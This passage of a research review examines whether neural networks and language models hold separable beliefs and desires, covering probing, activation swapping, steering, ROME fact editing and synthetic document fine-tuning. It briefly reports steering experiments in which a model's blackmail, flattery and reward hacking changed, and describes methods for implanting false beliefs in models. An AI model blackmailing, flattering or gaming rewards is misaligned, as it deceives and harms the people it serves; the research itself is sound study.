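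One worry is that a system that only produces text can't really act. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some language models control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by writing would still have desires. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. ChatGPT running GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the other role. Coding agents provide stronger evidence of goals, because they split a task into steps, run tests and revise plans that fail.

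Against this, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that users set these agents' goals and that each session starts afresh. Training may also have produced a patchwork of habits instead of a coherent set of desires. They regard instability as potentially the most serious problem, because slightly rewording a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own desires, or the model may have one stable desire, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different users without believing them all.

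That last suggestion would be very hard to test by behaviour alone, because almost any answer might please someone. Borrowed or short-lived goals seem less of a problem. The agent in the key example also gets its goal from an instruction, and its belief can still be separate from that goal. Such a goal counts if some state holds it while the model acts, and that state combines with what the model takes to be true. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly think representationalists have the easier question, since researchers can examine everything inside a language model.

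The experiments with GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* show how easily beliefs and desires can be confused. The model moved through a grid towards a goal square, and it always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way. But after the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It might have falsely believed that it needed the key, or it might have been drawn to keys even without that belief. A simple first check would have been to ask it what the key was for.

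On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the researchers decoded from the model's activations. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from false beliefs rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The true share of mistakes caused by false beliefs is probably lower, because an inaccurate map would make some wrong moves look right by chance.

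They then tried to change the map by copying in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal square was somewhere else. This affected the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the one just before the move. Even moving the goal square changed only what the model should believe, because its goal was still to reach that square.

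### Steering preferences and emotions

Researchers have come closer to editing desires by steering preferences and emotions. Candidates for desire-like states include Gilg and colleagues' direction for how much a model likes a task and the emotion representations that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Zare, altering the emotion representations affected blackmail and flattery, as well as the model's preferences and how often it engaged in reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

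A change in preferences doesn't show that beliefs stayed the same. In people, fear can make a danger seem more likely as well as worse. The choice to blackmail depends on both probability and utility, so an increase in blackmail could come from a stronger desire for the result or a stronger belief that blackmail will work.

An experimenter would have to steer the model and then ask it how likely the blackmail is to succeed. General knowledge questions would be a useful control but wouldn't be enough, because a model could still correctly name the capital of France while misjudging its chances of getting caught. The results Zare describes don't show whether the steering changed either kind of answer. They are good evidence that emotion representations affect choices, but much weaker evidence that these representations do so by changing desires alone.

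According to Zare, Claude represents the emotion of the current speaker in a conversation separately from that of the other person. But the directions for the current speaker's emotion overlap with ones that Sofroniew and colleagues extracted from stories about other people. A direction that guides the model's own choices may therefore also help it describe how a character feels, and editing that direction could change both the choices and the descriptions.

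### A network built with two channels

The clearest separation of belief and desire is in a network designed to have it. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, an observer network predicts which of 24 places a simulated pedestrian is going to. There are four places in each of six categories, such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may falsely believe that some places are closed. The pedestrian picks a category, then a place in it that they believe is open.

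The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences, π̂, from ten of their past trips. It estimates which places they believe are open, b̂, from the same trips and five recent ones. A final component then receives

π̂, b̂ and a summary of the current journey,

and predicts the destination. The researchers trained π̂ and b̂ on the correct answers from the simulator, so the network didn't have to discover that preferences and beliefs were different things.

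To see what each channel contributed, they trained one version without the desire channel and another without the belief channel. Losing the desire channel made the predictions much less accurate. Losing the belief channel changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. This was probably in part because false beliefs were rare, with at most five of the 24 places believed closed. The network was also poor at recognising them. It labelled about 76 per cent of places correctly as believed open or closed, whereas calling every place open would have been right about 86 per cent of the time. (It did worse on this measure partly because its training penalised missing a closed place more heavily.)

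The researchers then edited each channel halfway through a journey. Replacing a pedestrian's preferences with an equal preference for the four places in another category raised the predicted probability of that category by 34 percentage points on average. With more realistic preferences, averaged from other journeys, the increase was about 15 points. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 points for pedestrians the network hadn't seen in training. In the simulator, people never set out for places they believe are closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero.

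The belief channel is therefore separate from the desire channel, but it does only a small part of what a belief should do. Training the network with more false beliefs improved the channel. Its F1 score for places believed closed, which reflects both missed closures and false alarms, rose from 0.39 to 0.52 out of 1. Treating every place as open also changed predictions about twice as much as before.

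In another test, the researchers gave the simulated pedestrian the same new belief or preference that the edit was meant to produce and checked where the pedestrian went. The edited network ranked that destination first in 6 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the type of edit and how common false beliefs were. It ranked the destination in its top five in 33 to 47 per cent of cases, more often than in a comparison with shuffled destinations. Preference edits did best when the network had trained on many false beliefs. These results are moderate evidence that the edits change what they are labelled as changing, with stronger evidence for preferences than for beliefs.

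The separation is expected, because the wiring prevents a change in b̂ from altering π̂ once the network has computed both. The network's own task was always to predict destinations, and nobody tried to change its beliefs while giving it a different goal.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to vary a network's information and its own goal independently, then swap each alone and both together, as the two-factor design requires. Someone may have run such an experiment without describing it in terms of belief and desire. But the experiments above, for different reasons, could not have produced the required pattern of results.

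Neither the maze network nor the Sokoban network had an instruction that could change its goal, so researchers could edit what looked like a belief but couldn't check whether the edited belief would serve another goal. Emotion steering changes something closer to a goal, but it needs to be paired with measurements of the model's factual beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions would achieve. The observer network has separate channels for belief and desire, but its designers built them in, and they describe other agents. Researchers also edited only one channel at a time, so the results can't show whether a new belief and a new desire would combine correctly.

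The missing experiment requires a network that has learned its own representations and takes its goal as an input. A language model in a grid world meets both conditions. Researchers could tell GPT-OSS-20B to reach a square in some runs and avoid it in others, and ask it where the square is and what it is trying to do. Finding a suitable edit would be difficult. Copying activations across every layer just before the model moves could transfer the instruction along with the map, or transfer only the move. If the instruction comes after the grid description, copying activations only at the tokens that describe the grid would be safer, because those activations can't contain information about the goal. This would test whether the model acts on the changed belief under either goal, but researchers would still need a separate edit for the goal.

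## Do language models store a character's belief apart from reality?

Swapping experiments have revealed much more about the beliefs a network attributes to characters than about the network's own beliefs. They are also relevant to an older theory that, in people, a belief and a mere supposition can have the same format and differ only in how the mind uses them.

### The same code in different boxes

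Nichols and Stich proposed the theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* to explain pretend play. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, two-year-olds pretended to fill two cups with tea or juice, and the experimenter turned one cup upside down and shook it. When the experimenter asked for the empty cup, the children pointed to the one that had been turned over, although both had always been empty. They had drawn a sensible inference about a drink they presumably didn't believe was there.

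Nichols and Stich explain this by adding a "Possible World Box" to the belief box and the desire box. It holds representations of what the world would be like under some assumption. They suspect that people also use it to reason about hypothetical situations and to work out what others believe. Its contents are in the same "code" as beliefs, which means they get their meaning in the same way and the same inference processes work on both. When a pretence starts, the mind copies its beliefs into this box, except those that conflict with the premise. A child can therefore use ordinary knowledge about cups to work out what happens to pretend tea.

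Pretence and belief differ in their effects. One adult, asked to pretend that there was a noise in the basement, dialled 911 but made sure that the call didn't go through. Someone who believed there was a burglar would have wanted the police to come. Nichols and Stich, like others who use the term "belief box", use it to mean a shared causal role, not a place in the brain.

If the same-code account is true of language models, a model represents "the cup is blue" in the same format whether the text presents it as a fact or as Anna's belief, and something else determines how the model uses it. Alternatively, a model could have one format for people's beliefs and another for facts.

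### Reading and steering a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories to look for both kinds of information in Mistral-7B. In one example, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The story ends with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." The researchers trained some probes to detect whether the statement was true in the story, which they called the oracle's view, and others to detect whether Noor would believe it.

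Probes on many attention heads could read the oracle's view accurately. Most heads gave no information about Noor's view, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 per cent accurate. Let o be +1 if the statement is true in the story and −1 if it is false, and let v be +1 if Noor saw the replacement and −1 if she didn't. Noor's view of the statement is then

p = o × v.

As with the disc colours in Othello, a weighted sum of o and v can't produce this product. A linear probe that recovers p therefore suggests that the model has already combined what happened with who saw it.

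Bortoletto and colleagues extended the probing to 12 models and added controls. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, and probes given only a few of the main directions of variation in the activations kept most of their accuracy. Both results suggest that the probes weren't just memorising examples. Probes could read the oracle's view from the first layers, with 95 per cent accuracy even in a model with 70 million parameters. The protagonist's view appeared in the middle layers, and accuracy reached about 80 per cent in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 60 per cent in a Pythia model of similar size. Adding ten random tokens to the statement lowered accuracy for the protagonist's view but hardly affected the oracle's.

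This doesn't necessarily mean that models understand reality better than they understand other minds. The pitcher's contents change in both versions of the story, so the true statement always names the new contents. A probe could succeed by checking whether a statement matches the contents mentioned last, which might explain why such a small model did so well. The shuffled labels can't rule this out, because they only test for memorising.

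Zhu and colleagues also steered Mistral along a direction that distinguished "the protagonist believes this but it is false" from the other combinations. Before steering, the model correctly identified the protagonist's belief in 95 per cent of stories where the protagonist saw the change and 33 per cent of those where they didn't. Steering changed these figures to 85 and 66 per cent, while random directions had almost no effect.

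The share of stories for which the model got both versions right is a better measure. A model that always named the original contents would get every false-belief story right but never both versions. Steering raised this share from 31 to 58 per cent in Mistral. In DeepSeek-7B, it raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 47 to 74 per cent, but the share with both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. Steering seems mostly to have pushed DeepSeek's answers towards the outdated contents, without making them depend more on what the character saw. Bortoletto and colleagues had more success with a simpler method, which added the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers. It raised the share from 47 to 91 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

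### Looking back through the story

Steering can show that a direction matters without showing how a model gets from a story to a character's belief. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* traces this process in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains. The model appears to find the answer in four steps:

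1. It gives each character, container and drink an "ordering ID", a pattern of activations that records whether it came first or second. Bob, the jar and beer are first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are second.
2. It copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", alongside coffee's own ID. The copies work as an address, and are in place by around layers 33 to 38.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt. Attention finds the matching address and brings back the drink's ID, "second".
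4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses this ID to find the second drink and brings back the word "coffee".

The researchers call steps 3 and 4 "lookbacks". In each, the model has stored the same information in two places, and attention uses one copy to find the other.

They tested the account by copying the last token's activations into the original story from another one, in which Carla comes first and pours tea. After layer 56, the copied activations should contain the word "tea", so the model should answer "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, they should contain only the ID "first". Since the first drink in the original story is beer, the model should then answer "beer", which isn't the right answer in either story. Llama's answers consistently changed in both ways across 80 pairs of stories. This is very good evidence for the ordering IDs, because copying a drink, or a belief about one,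 wouldn't produce the answer "beer".

The model uses another lookback if the text says that Bob can observe Carla. It forms an ID for the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use that ID to retrieve information about Carla. The researchers changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink by copying activations from a story where Bob could see Carla into one where he couldn't. Copying only the activations for the visibility sentence worked up to layer 23, and copying only those for the question worked after layer 31. In between, they had to copy both, as expected if the model needed matching IDs in the two places. They could not establish exactly what information the model retrieves.

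These stories provide less evidence about whether a model stores belief separately from reality. Nobody refills a container, so a character may not know what is in it but is never mistaken about it. A model could go through all four steps just to work out who poured what.

### One format and two routers

Steele and colleagues gave models prompts in which a character's belief conflicts with reality. A typical prompt begins "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and ends with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is". The researchers varied the order of the first two sentences so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour. They also included a few worked examples with different wording, because models trained only to predict text often repeated the last colour when given no examples. The three main models then answered both kinds of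 question correctly at least 90 per cent of the time.

In the first experiment, the researchers found a subspace of the activations at the colour word that controlled the answer about Anna's belief. They used distributed alignment search, which fits a subspace by swapping activations between inputs. When they swapped in another colour within this subspace, the answer changed to that colour. They then tested the subspace on the question about reality, and tested a subspace fitted to reality on the question about belief. Each was 87 to 95 per cent as effective on the other question as on the one it was fitted to, compared with 3 per cent for random subspaces. Steele and colleagues call what they found a value slot. Because the believed colour and the true colour are at different words, the slot makes more sense as a shared format than as a single storage place.

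The second experiment changed activations at the last token of the question. When a prompt ends "The cup is", models normally treat it as a question about reality and answer "red". The researchers replaced part of the activations with those from a text about someone's belief that a different object was green. Copying a colour should have made the model answer "green", while copying an instruction to report the belief should have made it answer "blue", the colour the character believed the cup to be. The model answered "blue" every time. Copying from a text about reality likewise made it switch from the believed colour to the true one. Steele and colleagues call the subspaces that cause these switches routers.

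The belief router and the reality router were nearly perpendicular, and neither had much effect on the other's question. Leakage is a router's effect on the wrong question divided by the right router's effect, after subtracting the effect of random subspaces from both.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of the value subspace | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Largest leakage between routers | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

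Before running the Mistral and OLMo experiments, the researchers decided that leakage below 0.30 would count as separation. A smaller Qwen model with further training had leakage of 0.20.

A swap can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so the researchers also removed each router from ordinary runs. In OLMo, removing the belief router cut accuracy on belief questions from 96 per cent to zero, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100 to 2 per cent. The answers moved towards the other colour. Removing the router for the other type of question, or a random subspace, had little effect. The results were similar in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, although its accuracy before removal was only 60 per cent on belief questions and 77 per cent on reality questions. These results make it much more likely that the models normally use the routers.

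Models also use the value format for beliefs they have to infer. If Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red, Carol should think it is blue. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the answer about 99 per cent of the time. When the text directly stated a belief, adding a sentence about who saw what almost never changed the answer. Yet in models without further training, a subspace fitted to one kind of belief was 74 to 97 per cent as effective on the other. Inferred and stated beliefs therefore seem to have largely the same format, even though they arise in quite different ways.

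These experiments used a few sentence templates on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Every answer was a colour, or a material in one check, so the experiments don't show whether a model would use Anna's belief to predict what she would do. In one control, copying activations from a text about belief into a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted Qwen's answer, apparently because the copied activations were slightly unnatural. In Mistral, the result was too close to that of a random subspace to be informative.

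### A perfect probe and a swap that disagree

Someone using only probes might have reached the opposite conclusion about the value slot. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Steele and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether a colour word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. It was right every time in layers 1 to 28. The activations at the colour word therefore distinguish belief from reality, but swapping the value subspace there works almost equally well for both.

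Suppose the activations at a colour word are (c, f), where c represents the colour and f is a label that is +1 in the sentence about belief and −1 in the sentence about reality. A probe can read f perfectly. Swapping c changes the colour but not f, so the swap works the same way in both sentences. The two results are compatible because the label is present but isn't part of what represents the colour.

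This doesn't show that the model never uses f. The label might just be a trace of the nearby word "believes" or "reality", especially since a probe can read it in the first layer. But a router needs some way to select the right colour, and f could be the address it uses. Steele and colleagues suggest that the router may be close to the pointer in the lookback account, though they haven't tested this at the level of attention. Swapping f between the two colour words while leaving c unchanged could test whether the router relies on f. If it does, the model should now output that Anna thinks the cup is red and that it is really blue.

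### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

The same-code account also covers imagination and hypothetical reasoning. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied texts in which a cup has one colour in reality and another in a painting, in the past, in someone's belief or "if things were different". They fitted a subspace to one of these contexts and tested it on the others, using three models with about 3 billion parameters. They measured transfer as

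(success on other contexts − random success) ÷ (success on its own context − random success).

The average was 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon. The researchers had set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism, and some individual runs of Qwen and Falcon fell slightly below it. Subspaces fitted to paintings transferred least well. Belief didn't stand out from the other contexts, even though philosophers of language often treat it as a special case.

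The design of these texts could explain why belief shares a router with paintings but not with reality. Each text gave the cup just two colours, and only one was real, so a subspace that meant "give the colour that isn't the real one" would work equally well for beliefs, paintings and memories. Steele and colleagues accept that they haven't shown whether two such contexts have separate routers. A text that gave the cup one colour in reality, another in a painting and a third in Anna's belief would help to settle this.

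Models can make some finer distinctions. When a text said what Alice used to believe and what she believes now, the router for each belief had no effect on questions about the other, while a subspace for the colour transferred at 0.90. Those experiments used larger models with further training, so they don't show that the smaller models have more than a "not real" switch.

Networks trained on games show a similar division. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes transformers that learned several versions of Othello with conflicting rules. Probes trained on one version could edit the board in another almost as well as probes trained on that second version. The networks resolved conflicts between the rules through a more localised mechanism. This is independent evidence that networks can share a format for content while separately determining how to use that content, although the work doesn't involve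 beliefs about anyone's state of mind.

### Does a shared slot refute the uniqueness assumption?

The uniqueness assumption requires each attitude to have its own role, but not its own format. If the same-code account is right, a colour should have the same format whether it is real, believed or imagined. The shared value slot is therefore compatible with the assumption, and counts only against the much stronger claim that belief has a dedicated place or a special code.

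The routers don't establish the assumption either. They resemble the robot's table that marks "key in left room" as a fact or a target. But changing a mark in that table changes what the robot does with the entry, while changing a router only changes which colour completes a sentence. In the pretend burglary, pretence differed from belief in whether the person wanted the police to come, and the colour experiments have no equivalent difference. A model could treat "Anna believes the cup is blue" and "the cup is red" as two facts of the same kind and use a router to look up the relevant one. The two would then differ in content, but the model would have the same attitude to both.

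Another result from the work on paintings and hypotheticals is harder to reconcile with the uniqueness assumption. The researchers gave models a text that mentioned one colour and a rule that blue and green objects went to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen, intervening on a subspace fitted to the reported colour changed the report every time but never changed who received the object. Intervening on a subspace fitted to the recipient changed the recipient every time and the reported colour 32 per cent of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon, where intervening on the subspace for reports also changed the recipient 49 per cent of the time.

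If a model used one record to report a colour and another to reason about it, a single attitude would be spread over two relations. But each subspace was chosen only because it changed one output, so it may be just the part of a shared record that matters for that output. Researchers could instead fit one small subspace to both outputs. If swapping it changed the report and the recipient together on new examples, that would suggest that both depend on a shared record.

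### Whose reality is it?

Anna's belief is an attributed belief, and the cup's colour "in reality" is what is true in the story, not the model's own belief. The pitcher of almond milk doesn't exist, and a model can work out what is in it without believing that it does, just as a reader can say who committed the murder in a novel. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the oracle's view as the model's own, and Bortoletto and colleagues similarly describe it as a belief of the self. If the model has a belief of its own here, it might only be that the story says the cup is red.

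Arbitrary colours make this easy to miss, because the model has no previous information about the cup. An experimenter could instead use a story in which ripe bananas are blue but Anna believes they are red. The model should answer "red" when asked what Anna believes and "blue" when asked about the bananas in the story, and still tell a real shopper to look for yellow ones. Swapping the bananas' colour in the story should change the second answer but not the advice. The experimenter could then try to edit what the model itself takes to be true, perhaps along a truth direction, and check whether the advice changes while both answers about the story stay the same. If every edit that changed the story's facts also changed the advice, the model would lack what Nichols and Stich call "cognitive quarantine", which keeps people from believing what they only pretend.

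## Can one belief be changed while the others stay as they are?

People assume that beliefs are separate from each other. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) use this example in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* to explain propositional modularity. This is the claim that beliefs are discrete, meaningful states that can each act as a cause and that people can gain or lose one at a time.

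Ramsey and colleagues use Inspector Clouseau as an example of beliefs acting separately. The butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and either belief is enough to conclude that the butler is lying. They say that, on the common-sense view, there is a fact about which belief Clouseau used. He might have used only his belief about the train, even though he had known for weeks that the hotel was closed.

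Propositional modularity is independent of the uniqueness assumption that each attitude has its own role. A network could satisfy that assumption without being modular if it kept all its beliefs in one large state, separate from its goals. A robot might instead have a switch for each proposition, such as "the lamp is on", and use the same switch to predict how things will be and to decide what to bring about. The robot's states are modular because an engineer could flip any switch without affecting the rest, but none of them is a belief as opposed to a desire.

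### Sixteen statements about dogs, cats and fish

Older models of memory make it easy to remove one belief. In a semantic network, each proposition is a node with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A search of the network can finish without activating the node for "cats have paws", and deleting that node leaves the other propositions intact.

Ramsey and colleagues compared this with a small neural network, Network A, which they trained to judge 16 statements. Ten were true, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have gills", and six were false, such as "cats have gills" and "fish have legs". Each statement was a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The string went into 16 input units, which fed four hidden units, and these fed one output unit. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true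 statement and below 0.1 for every false one.

The trained network has 68 connection weights and five biases, constants that the hidden and output units add to their totals. None of these 73 numbers is specific to one statement, and many of them contribute to every answer. The network correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

The researchers then trained Network B on the same statements plus "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the extra statement. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two networks trained on exactly the same statements would usually differ throughout as well if their weights started at different random values. A better test would look for a change to Network A that added the new statement without changing its other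 answers.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, reconstructs the argument in four steps:

1. The network has no separate parts that each represent one proposition.
2. Therefore, the representation of a single proposition doesn't cause anything the network does.
3. Everyday psychology says that individual beliefs do cause things.
4. Therefore, if networks like this are the best models of human thought, everyday psychology is false.

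Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human minds worked this way, beliefs would not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning objects gave off, does not. They don't claim that human minds do work this way. Their argument applies only to networks that spread information widely, have hidden units with no clear meaning of their own, and are meant to describe thinking itself rather than the mechanism that underlies it.

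Ramsey and colleagues considered whether a belief could be a pattern of activation in the four hidden units. For "dogs have fur", the pattern was (21, 75, 73, 12). But a pattern exists only while the network is processing the statement, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they aren't thinking about it. The network's disposition to produce the pattern lasts, but all of its dispositions come from the same weights, and Ramsey and colleagues saw no way for one to be active while another was idle.

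### Spread out but separable

Egan objects that a representation can be spread over many units and still be a cause. Geneticists can say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia even if the gene's complex chemical structure has no special significance in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could be a cause even if a theory of weights and activations had no term for it.

In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel offered a counterexample based on the hidden units of a simple distributed network. They argued that a representation could be inactive even though it shared units with an active one. According to Egan, a single representation can be added to or deleted from their network. Philosophers have disputed whether the parts of the network that act separately are really distributed, but a simpler example shows that representations can be distributed and still act separately.

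Suppose a network has two weights, w = (2, 1), and judges a statement with the code x by computing w · x. A positive result means "true", a negative one means "false", and zero means that the network has no opinion. "The keys are in the refrigerator" has the code (1, 1), and "the train is out of service" has the code (1, −1). The results are 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1, so the network accepts both statements, and both weights contribute to both answers. But the weights are also equal to a sum of two parts:

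(2, 1) = 1.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1).

The part 1.5 × (1, 1) contributes 3 to the answer about the keys and exactly 0 to the answer about the train. Removing it leaves (0.5, −0.5), which gives 0 for the keys and still 1 for the train. Like Henry, the network has lost one belief and no others. In a clear sense, its belief about the keys also played no part in its answer about the train.

This works because the two codes are at right angles. If "the hotel is closed" had the code (1, 0), the same edit would reduce its result from 2 to 0.5. In Network A, the codes for "dogs have fur" and "cats have fur" each contain eight ones, six of them in the same positions, so an edit to one belief would probably affect the other. The same overlap presumably helped the network classify new statements. Beliefs may therefore be harder to change separately in a network that generalises well.

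Ramsey and colleagues accept that their argument would be seriously undermined if someone discovered a hidden but discrete code in their networks. They put the burden of finding one on their critics.

### Which belief did the work?

The philosopher Andy Clark tried to identify active beliefs without looking for separate parts. On his account, a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 wouldn't have called without believing there had been a crash, but would still have called without believing that cats have fur.

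Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replies that Clark's test fails when several beliefs could lead to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and still concluded that the butler was lying. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train wasn't a cause of his conclusion.

This is the problem of backup mechanisms again, and an artificial network allows a partial solution. An experimenter could remove the belief about the train while keeping every state related to the hotel at its value from the original run. If the network no longer drew the conclusion, it had been relying on the belief about the train. But the experimenter would first have to find the states to hold fixed, and Ramsey and colleagues doubt that this is possible in a distributed network.

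In a later book, *Associative Engines*, Clark denied that everyday psychology needs beliefs to be straightforward causes. He added that a system can have beliefs only if it is conscious and can judge that it has misapplied a concept. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, objected that a pet cat almost certainly can't make such judgements, though many people would insist that it has beliefs.

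By then, Stich had also lost confidence in the step from "everyday psychology is false" to "beliefs don't exist". People were badly wrong about the planets before Copernicus, but the planets existed. If everyday psychology is badly wrong about beliefs, there may be no fact about whether beliefs don't exist or do exist but differ from what people thought. Researchers can still investigate whether a network's belief-like states are separable without settling that question.

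Egan also points out that, strictly speaking, people rarely lose just one belief. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that nobody can ring him. In these experiments, a successful edit should therefore change the beliefs that depend on the edited one and leave unrelated beliefs alone.

### Rewriting a fact in the weights

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a language model's weights. To find where models store facts, they first used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they scrambled the activations for "The Space Needle", then restored them one place at a time to see which brought back the answer "Seattle". Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject had a large effect, and the multi-layer perceptrons there seemed especially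 important.

ROME treats one of these perceptrons' tables of weights, W, as a memory that turns a pattern k for the subject into a pattern v for what the model recalls about it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it finds a v_new that makes the model answer "Rome" and sets

W_new = W + (v_new − W k) uᵀ ÷ (uᵀ k).

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v_new. The method chooses the direction u to disturb other common patterns as little as possible, and the edit does not affect any pattern at right angles to u. With u = k, this formula gives the edit that removed the belief about the keys in the two-weight network. Discrete changes to distributed storage are therefore possible in real language models, at least approximately.

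After researchers edited false facts into GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing.

Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that causal tracing was a poor guide to where edits would work. In the language model GPT-J, the choice of layer alone explained about 95 per cent of the variation in how well ROME's edits succeeded. How strongly tracing had linked each fact to that layer added almost nothing to the explanation. Edits often worked in layers where tracing suggested that the fact wasn't stored. An edit may therefore succeed by overriding a belief stored elsewhere in the network, so its success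 is weak evidence that the edited weights had contained that belief.

Editing one fact in a model should also change the facts that follow from it. If a model learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, for example, it should also infer that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested this with about 5,000 edits and found that methods that changed the target fact often failed to change the facts that followed from it.

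Zexuan Zhong and colleagues measured the same problem with questions that required several steps, such as who is married to a country's prime minister after an edit has changed the prime minister. GPT-J answered 43.4 per cent of these questions correctly before any edits. After editing with ROME, it gave the new fact 90.8 per cent of the time when asked directly, but its answers to the multi-step questions were consistent with that fact only 7.6 per cent of the time. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised the multi-step figure to 18.1 per cent.

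These edits were too discrete in one respect, because they changed an answer without changing much of what should have depended on it. That is closer to replacing a memorised sentence than to changing a belief. People can fail in a similar way. Participants in the warehouse fire experiment remembered a correction but kept reasoning from the original story. But if a model almost never uses an edited fact in its reasoning, there is little reason to say that it believes that fact.

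### Teaching a false fact with documents

A more recent method changes beliefs through further training. In synthetic document fine-tuning, which Rowan Wang and colleagues described in 2025, another language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true. Researchers then train the target model to predict this text, much as it first learned from ordinary text.

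In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method on Llama 3.3 70B with AlphaEdit, a newer method of editing weights directly, and with a persuasive prompt selected from 20 candidates for each fact. They used 24 false facts, ranging from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a tag that marked the synthetic documents, the model tended to bring up the false fact when answering unrelated questions.

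Slocum and colleagues then tested how deeply the models believed each false fact. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents containing the false fact usually used it in tasks like these. So did models that had read it in a prompt, but models edited with AlphaEdit performed poorly. When the researchers told the models to reason from first principles, or had another model argue against the false fact, the prompted models often abandoned it. The models trained on documents mostly kept it, except when it was obviously false.

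Truth probes gave a less clear result. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements tended to classify the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But this also happened with claims that had only appeared in the model's prompt, so the probe couldn't distinguish a firm belief from one that would change under questioning.

The researchers therefore ran a harder test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts they hadn't implanted, and searched for any direction that separated true from false. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues note that a detectable difference needn't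 mean disbelief. For example, the probes may have picked up traces of the synthetic documents' wording, which expressed surprise more often than ordinary text does.

These results are good evidence that training can produce a false belief that guides many tasks, but weaker evidence that anyone has changed one belief alone. The documents for each fact are based on a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including supporting evidence and possible consequences. A model trained on them therefore learns many related claims. When it applies the fact to a new question, it may be inferring a consequence or drawing on one that the documents supplied.

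The new beliefs can also be inconsistent. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's terms, the training may have added a new fragment without removing the old one.

### Side effects and temporary beliefs

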